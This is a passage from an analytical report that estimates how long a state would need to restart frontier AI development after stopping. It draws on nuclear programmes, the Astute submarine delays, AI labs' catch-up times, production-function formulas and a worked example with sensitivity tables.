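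A programme can start to lose its institutions even if it never stops. After the Soviet collapse, senior US officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, although the country still had thousands to maintain. Ritchie describes how officers found fewer reasons to pursue a nuclear career and the Defense Department eliminated the post of its principal adviser on nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1990s, critics complained that no senior official was in charge and that no one was planning to retain the skills. The government then tried to reverse the decline.

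A state that gave up frontier AI would have less reason to keep such an office. If it later decided to resume, it might need the first months to settle who could requisition chips, recall staff and approve a training run. An analyst can add that time directly to the estimate. A small permanent office with a written plan could avoid most of that delay.

### A shipyard after a gap

None of these nuclear programmes restarted, so they provide little evidence of what restarting costs. Britain's submarine industry did restart, and its accounts are public. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness designed the Vanguard class of nuclear submarines in the 1980s. By the time the government ordered the next class, Astute, in March 1997, much of the design team had dispersed, and the yard had cut most of its workforce as the Vanguard work ran down.

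The first Astute boat was due in service in mid-2005. By 2009 the programme was 57 months late, and the first three boats were £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. The plan had allowed about 99 months from contract to service, so the delay multiplied the time by

(99 + 57) ÷ 99 ≈ 1.6

In *Learning from Experience* (2011), Schank and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, attributed much of the trouble to skills that had faded during the gap. But the builders were also adopting new design software, and the Ministry of Defence had given the contractor more responsibility while cutting its own technical staff. The factor of 1.6 is therefore an upper bound on the effect of lost know-how in this case.

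Britain also had help that a state restarting alone might not get. The American submarine builder Electric Boat had kept designing submarines, and in 2003 it began sending experienced staff to Barrow. Without them, the delay would probably have been longer. Restarting AI development would probably also take longer if every leading state had stopped, because no laboratory would have engineers with recent experience of a frontier training run.

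An analyst should not apply the factor of 1.6 on top of an allowance for failed training runs, because both account for relearning. The factor is more useful as a check. If an analyst expects a practised team to need ten months and an out-of-practice one eleven, the Astute record is a reason to ask why lost practice should matter so much less in AI than in submarine building. There may be a good reason, since engineers can repeat a small training run in days, but the analyst should state it.

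### How fast new AI teams have caught up

The closest evidence from AI comes from companies that reached the frontier late or fell behind and rebuilt. The table gives the dates of public announcements, so some of the work began earlier.

| Company | Start | Model near the frontier | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 |
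| Meta | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9–10 |

Elon Musk announced xAI with a founding team of 12, including researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company says it built a data centre with 100,000 H100s in 122 days in 2024 and then doubled it. It trained Grok 3 there, and the model was competitive with the best models at the time on several tests.

DeepSeek needed far fewer chips. It reported using 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China) for the main training run of V3, the base model for R1. But the 18 months understate how long it took to build up its capability, because the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek had employed AI engineers for years and had bought about 10,000 A100s before export controls began. According to press reports, DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff.

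Meta is the closest case to a restart. It had trained large models for years, but Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It recruited dozens of researchers from competitors, some with pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million. Meta already had the chips, having planned for more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025. The laboratory released Muse Spark a little over nine months after Meta announced the laboratory, and a year after Llama 4.

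Meta needed most of a year to return to a moving frontier, even with its chips, data and much of its staff in place. An analyst who expects a state to return in less than nine months should therefore have a specific reason.

### Why a state alone would usually take longer

A rich company in an open market can buy what it lacks. xAI and Meta hired people who had recently worked on frontier models. A state that had been out of the field for five years would have to recall people who were out of practice, or attract foreigners to a project that other governments might oppose. The companies could also order chips from Nvidia, learn from papers about recent models and compare their results with those of publicly available models. A state that restarted in breach of an agreement could lose access to the chips and many of these other resources.

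Their build-up times are therefore best treated as a rough lower bound for a state that restarts alone and wants to reach a frontier that is still advancing. A state could be faster under some conditions. A government can requisition data centres and order contractors to drop other work, while xAI had to wait its turn for equipment. A saved model can also do some of the engineering, and the agents available in late 2026 are much more capable than those that helped build Grok 3.

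The bound does not apply to a state that only wants to regain its old level of capability, because it can load its saved weights or, if it has lost them, repeat a training run that worked before.

The table includes only companies that succeeded. Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 its leaders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. It had enough money and hired in the same open market as the companies in the table. A state should therefore also consider the chance that its restart fails altogether, because an average of 9, 18 and 19 months leaves out that possibility.

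### How much the cases can correct

These cases are most useful for finding what an estimate has omitted. If an estimate contains only smooth yearly rates, the Iraqi case is a reason to look for an event that could remove an input in a day, such as a raid, a handover or a sale for scrap. If an estimate treats ten years of permitted research as ten idle years, the Swedish case suggests that its figure for the loss is too high. The South African case is a warning against counting many small losses while the state still has the input that takes longest to rebuild.

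No case gives a yearly rate of decay for AI. Iraq lost its plants to bombs and inspectors while sanctions impoverished its scientists, so the effect of not practising can't be separated from the effects of those losses. A state that gave up frontier AI in peacetime might keep its laboratories and a growing economy.

The outcome also affects which cases people study. Auditors examined Astute, and Fogbank before it, because they had gone wrong; nobody investigates a factory that restarts on time. The best-known AI entrants drew attention because they succeeded. The industrial cases therefore probably make restarts look too slow, and the AI cases make them look too fast. Averaging the two would not remove these biases, because nobody knows how large they are.

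The nuclear cases also likely understate how long a restart would take when the frontier moves, even if the losses of staff and equipment are the same. A European centrifuge design from the 1980s would still have been useful to Iraq in 2003. But a state that stopped AI work 12 years before the end of 2026 would have stopped in 2014, three years before the Transformer, and its best engineers would have learned on types of model that hardly anyone now trains.

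## Combining the rates into one estimate

To estimate how soon a government could resume, an analyst has to combine the yearly rates for the individual inputs. Averaging them does not work, because a training run needs both people and chips.

### Three ways to combine people and chips

Let L be the share of usable staff that a state still has, C the share of its compute that it still has, and R the pace of research that the two together support, all relative to the day it stopped.

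If people and chips cannot replace each other at all, the scarcer one sets the pace. Economists call this a Leontief function:

R = min(L, C)

In a Cobb-Douglas function the inputs multiply, and a weight w between 0 and 1 expresses how much compute matters:

R = L¹⁻ʷ × Cʷ

The third formula allows any degree of substitution. It has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

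R = [(1 − w)Lᵖ + wCᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function approaches the Leontief function as σ, the elasticity of substitution, approaches 0, and the Cobb-Douglas function as σ approaches 1. It becomes a weighted average only if σ is infinite, so an analyst who averages the inputs is assuming that chips can fully replace engineers.

The table applies the formulas to two invented states that have each kept 60% of their staff, with equal weights (w = 0.5). The values of σ come from studies discussed below.

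| Formula | 20% of compute left | 2% of compute left |
|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 20% | 2% |
| CES, σ = 0.61 | 32% | 5% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 35% | 11% |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 38% | 23% |
| Average | 40% | 31% |

The choice of formula matters most when one input is almost gone. The highest result is twice the lowest when the state still has a fifth of its compute, but about 15 times the lowest when it has only a fiftieth.

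### Can chips replace researchers?

Most research on this question concerns whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the compute and staffing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and staff good substitutes.

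Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to a frontier model instead of raw compute. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff because frontier models grew so fast, yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case. If this version is right, a state can run fewer useful experiments each year as frontier models elsewhere grow, even if it keeps every chip.

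Both estimates use only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A different fixed share would not change σ, but a share that changed over time could distort both results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others a year later, calls the findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate.

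*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from a model of AI's effect on the economy. Comparable models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily machines replace workers across the economy, so the central value does not rest on data from AI laboratories.

Tadepalli's model also limits how far extra chips can make up for missing engineers. If AI models can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited chips can raise research output by a factor of at most

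(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With α = 0.26 and σ = 0.61, the limit is about 2.2. It falls to 1.4 if σ is 0 and rises to 5.9 if σ is 0.83.

Cobb-Douglas is popular partly because it is easy to work with. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses it for AI research but notes that it may be only a convenient summary with reasonable properties. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also starts from it, but notes that if scientists are harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas implies, it may be best to spend more on them. A government choosing between paying former engineers and storing chips faces a similar decision.

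*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* averages yearly growth rates, weighting each input by its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, losing 9% of staff and 4% of compute in a year would reduce research effort by 5.7%. The method assumes that the company has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, and it works best for small changes. It is therefore poorly suited to a state that loses 40% of its compute in a day, because the loss is large and the state did not choose the resulting mix.

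For research beyond the old frontier, it is reasonable to use CES with σ near 0.6 and report the Leontief and Cobb-Douglas results as a range. None of these estimates comes from an AI programme whose staff and compute were both shrinking. All three formulas treat staff as one quantity. Tadepalli objects that by this logic enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

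### From remaining inputs to a date

The formulas give the pace of research, but a restart also involves tasks with their own durations. The state can recall staff, obtain chips and refresh its data in parallel, but the runs that follow have to happen in order:

rebuild time = longest of (staff, chips, data) + test runs + failed runs + main run + later training

Adding staff does not shorten the second part much. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the need to divide and coordinate their work and combine the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

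The length of the main run depends on how much compute the target takes, and better methods reduce that amount every year. The estimates that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites range from a 1.5-fold yearly reduction, for pretraining at small scale, to a tenfold one for the whole process. Its own calculation uses a threefold reduction. One parameter, m, can represent this in the estimate. It is the factor by which newer methods reduce the state's own compute needs each year:

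compute needed after t years = compute used in the last main run × (q ÷ m)ᵗ

Here q is the factor by which the target grows each year, measured by the compute needed to reach it with the old methods. If the target is the old level of capability, q = 1. If the target is to keep up with other states that make their training runs 2.5 times as large and their methods three times as efficient each year, q = 7.5.

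The value of m depends on what the state can copy. If it can copy everything, m = 3, and the compute it needs to match the newest models grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If it can copy only enough for m = 2, the factor is 3.75, and after three years it needs 3.4 times as much compute as it would with full copying. Retraining a model of the old level with m = 3 would take only 1/27 of the original compute after three years. If nobody has improved the methods during a pause, m = 1.

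### A worked state

Suppose a state stops frontier AI development when it has 500 experienced frontier staff and 100,000 H100-equivalents. It owns 60,000 of these at home and rents 40,000 abroad. It has archived its training corpus, documented its code and saved the weights of its last model. These figures are invented.

Its last main training run took 120,000 H100-months, a tenth of what its chips can supply in a year. (One H100-month is the work one H100-equivalent does in a month.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took about the same share of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

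We assume the state can load its old model within about a month, so the calculation covers the harder task of producing a new one. If the frontier is frozen, the training run must be as large as the state's last one (m = 1). If the frontier is moving, the new model must match whichever model is the world's best on the day the state decides to resume (m = 3). We also assume the state faces no legal delay and still has access to its own chips.

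| Figure | Low loss | Central | High loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who leave permitted AI work each year | 5% | 9% | 13% | Russian science; central value is the midpoint |
| Share of lost staff that the saved model replaces | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | Automation index; central value is the midpoint |
| Own chips that fail each year | 3% | 4% | 9% | Failure studies |
| Rented chips | All kept | All lost at once | All lost at once | Assumed |
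| Failed full-scale runs, years 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Failed full-scale runs, years 5 and 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Assumed |
| Yearly growth of frontier runs elsewhere | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold for three years, then 1.5-fold | As central | Cluster growth; the slowdown is assumed |
| Time to build a new data centre | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months | Fastest gigawatt plan for the first; the rest assumed |

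The split between emigration and other work, the shares who would return and the rates of skill loss are the same as in the earlier example with 1,000 engineers. The remaining figures are all assumed, and they apply to all three cases:

- Recalling staff takes 6 months.
- The project needs the equivalent of 300 of the original staff, and after the recall the state can train 10 more a month.
- With a moving frontier, staff need an extra month to learn new methods for each year they were away.
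- Getting the state's own chips back from their users takes 3 months, and so does refreshing the data.
- Test runs take 2 months, each failed run costs 2 months, and later training and testing take 3 months.
- If the state builds a data centre, it makes it large enough for a three-month main run. It builds only if this shortens the total.

In the central case, after five years the state has the equivalent of 328 staff and about 48,900 chips. If the frontier does not advance, the state needs about 17 months: 6 to recall staff, 2 for test runs, 4 for failed runs, 2.5 for the main run and 3 for later training.

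| Years since the stop | Usable staff, central | Own chips, central | Frozen frontier: low, central, high | Moving frontier: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 426 | 57,600 | 14, 15, 17 months | 16, 19, 21 months |
| 3 | 373 | 53,100 | 14, 15, 18 months | 20, 28, 48 months |
| 5 | 328 | 48,900 | 14, 17, 25 months | 22, 30, 52 months |
| 10 | 245 | 39,900 | 14, 24, 37 months | 26, 34, 52 months |

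If the frontier stays frozen, people are the limiting input in every case. Losing more than half of its compute over five years lengthens the state's main training run by little more than a month, but recalling the staff takes six months. A practised team with everything in place would need about six months for the test runs, main run and later training, so most of the delay after one year comes from reassembling the team.

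With a moving frontier, the binding input changes:

| Years since the stop | Low loss | Central | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | People | People |
| 3 | People | Chips | Chips |
| 5 | Chips | Chips | Chips |
| 10 | People | People | Chips |

In the central case after three years, matching the frontier takes 625,000 H100-equivalents running for three months, nearly 12 times what the state owns. After ten years it takes about 10.7 million. The estimate assumes that the state can pay for the chips and build a data centre of this size in only 18 months, so the ten-year figures for a moving frontier are probably too low. Because the frontier also advances during the rebuild, a state that needs 28 months to match today's best model will still be about 28 months behind when it finishes.

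The historical cases are a rough check on these results. With a moving frontier, the central estimate after one year is 19 months, about as long as xAI took to build a frontier team from nothing.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central case after five years.

| Change | Frozen frontier | Moving frontier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 30 months |
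| Nobody will sell the state new chips | 17 | 106 |
| A new data centre takes 36 months instead of 18 | 17 | 48 |
| The state has no AI model to help with the work | 30 | 35 |
| Fewer former staff would return (60% from permitted AI work, 10% from other jobs) | 25 | 31 |
| The project needs 400 staff instead of 300 | 25 | 30 |
| Four runs fail instead of two | 21 | 34 |
| The state keeps its rented chips | 16 | 30 |
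| Own chips fail at 9% a year instead of 4% | 18 | 30 |

If the frontier keeps moving, access to new chips matters far more than any other factor. Without it, the state would have to train on its ageing chips, and the main training run alone would take about seven years. The failure rate of the old chips makes no difference if the state is going to build a new data centre anyway.

With a frozen frontier, the state depends most on having a usable AI model and on its former staff being willing to return.

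No study has measured how σ behaves in a shrinking programme, but an assessor could ask the people who ran one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. To estimate decay, the assessor could ask the same managers what they would still achieve with half of each.

### When the option grows during a pause

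In all these cases the state's own stock of chips shrinks. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, both sides keep installing chips during a pause. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower agree to halt, and at some point the follower secretly resumes. Its progress each month has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × the remaining gap

The second part is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. It closes a share δ of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and more capable models.

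Both sides' capability stays frozen until then, so a follower that breaks the agreement later starts from the same level but with more chips.

| Months into the pause when the follower resumes | Months it needs to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind and would initially need 12 months to catch up, a target taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles each year. To fit the targets, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

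Research capacity quadruples in 24 months, but the catch-up time only about halves because diffusion does not grow with the number of chips. The time falls faster for a follower that relies only on its own research. If such a follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 1.2 months after two years.

Gan's model leaves out staff departures and fading know-how. To compare its growth with decay, we can assume that research capacity is proportional to the square root of the product of chips and staff. This is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights and diminishing returns to larger teams and clusters. Capacity then grows whenever chips increase proportionally faster than staff decline. In the central worked case, usable staff fall by an average of about 8% a year over the first five years, so chip growth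 of 9% a year would offset the loss. Gan assumes fourfold growth a year, which would outweigh the loss many times over.

The conclusion changes if chips cannot replace people. Under the Leontief formula, once staff are the scarcer input, capacity falls however many chips the state installs. The state in the worked example is close to this case. If its own 60,000 chips had doubled every six months for two years, it would have 960,000, and its main run would take about four days instead of two months. But its total rebuild time would fall only from about 15 months to 13, because it would still need to recall its staff and carry out the other runs.

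Growth also requires someone to keep buying chips. Gan assumes this will happen but acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. Companies might still buy chips to serve customers with existing models. Gan's result therefore suits a pause that leaves chip production unrestricted, while the declining stock in the worked example suits one that stops new deliveries.

### Errors that show in a finished estimate

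A reader can detect several mistakes without access to the underlying data:

- If the estimate averages the inputs, setting one of them to zero still leaves a large positive result.
- If it adds up tasks that could run in parallel, speeding up any of them shortens the total, even one that nobody is waiting for.
- An analyst who budgets only for the main run arrives at roughly a tenth of the compute that a comparable developer used for research and development.
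- Without a stated target, an estimate gives the same rebuild time for a frozen and a moving frontier.
- Counting better methods twice makes the chips needed for the newest models fall every year, even while leading clusters keep growing.
- If the analyst has left out step losses, the forecast is a smooth curve although the inventory includes rented chips or licences with an end date.
- A single figure such as 17.4 months, with no low or high case, suggests more precision than assumed staffing needs and failed runs can support.
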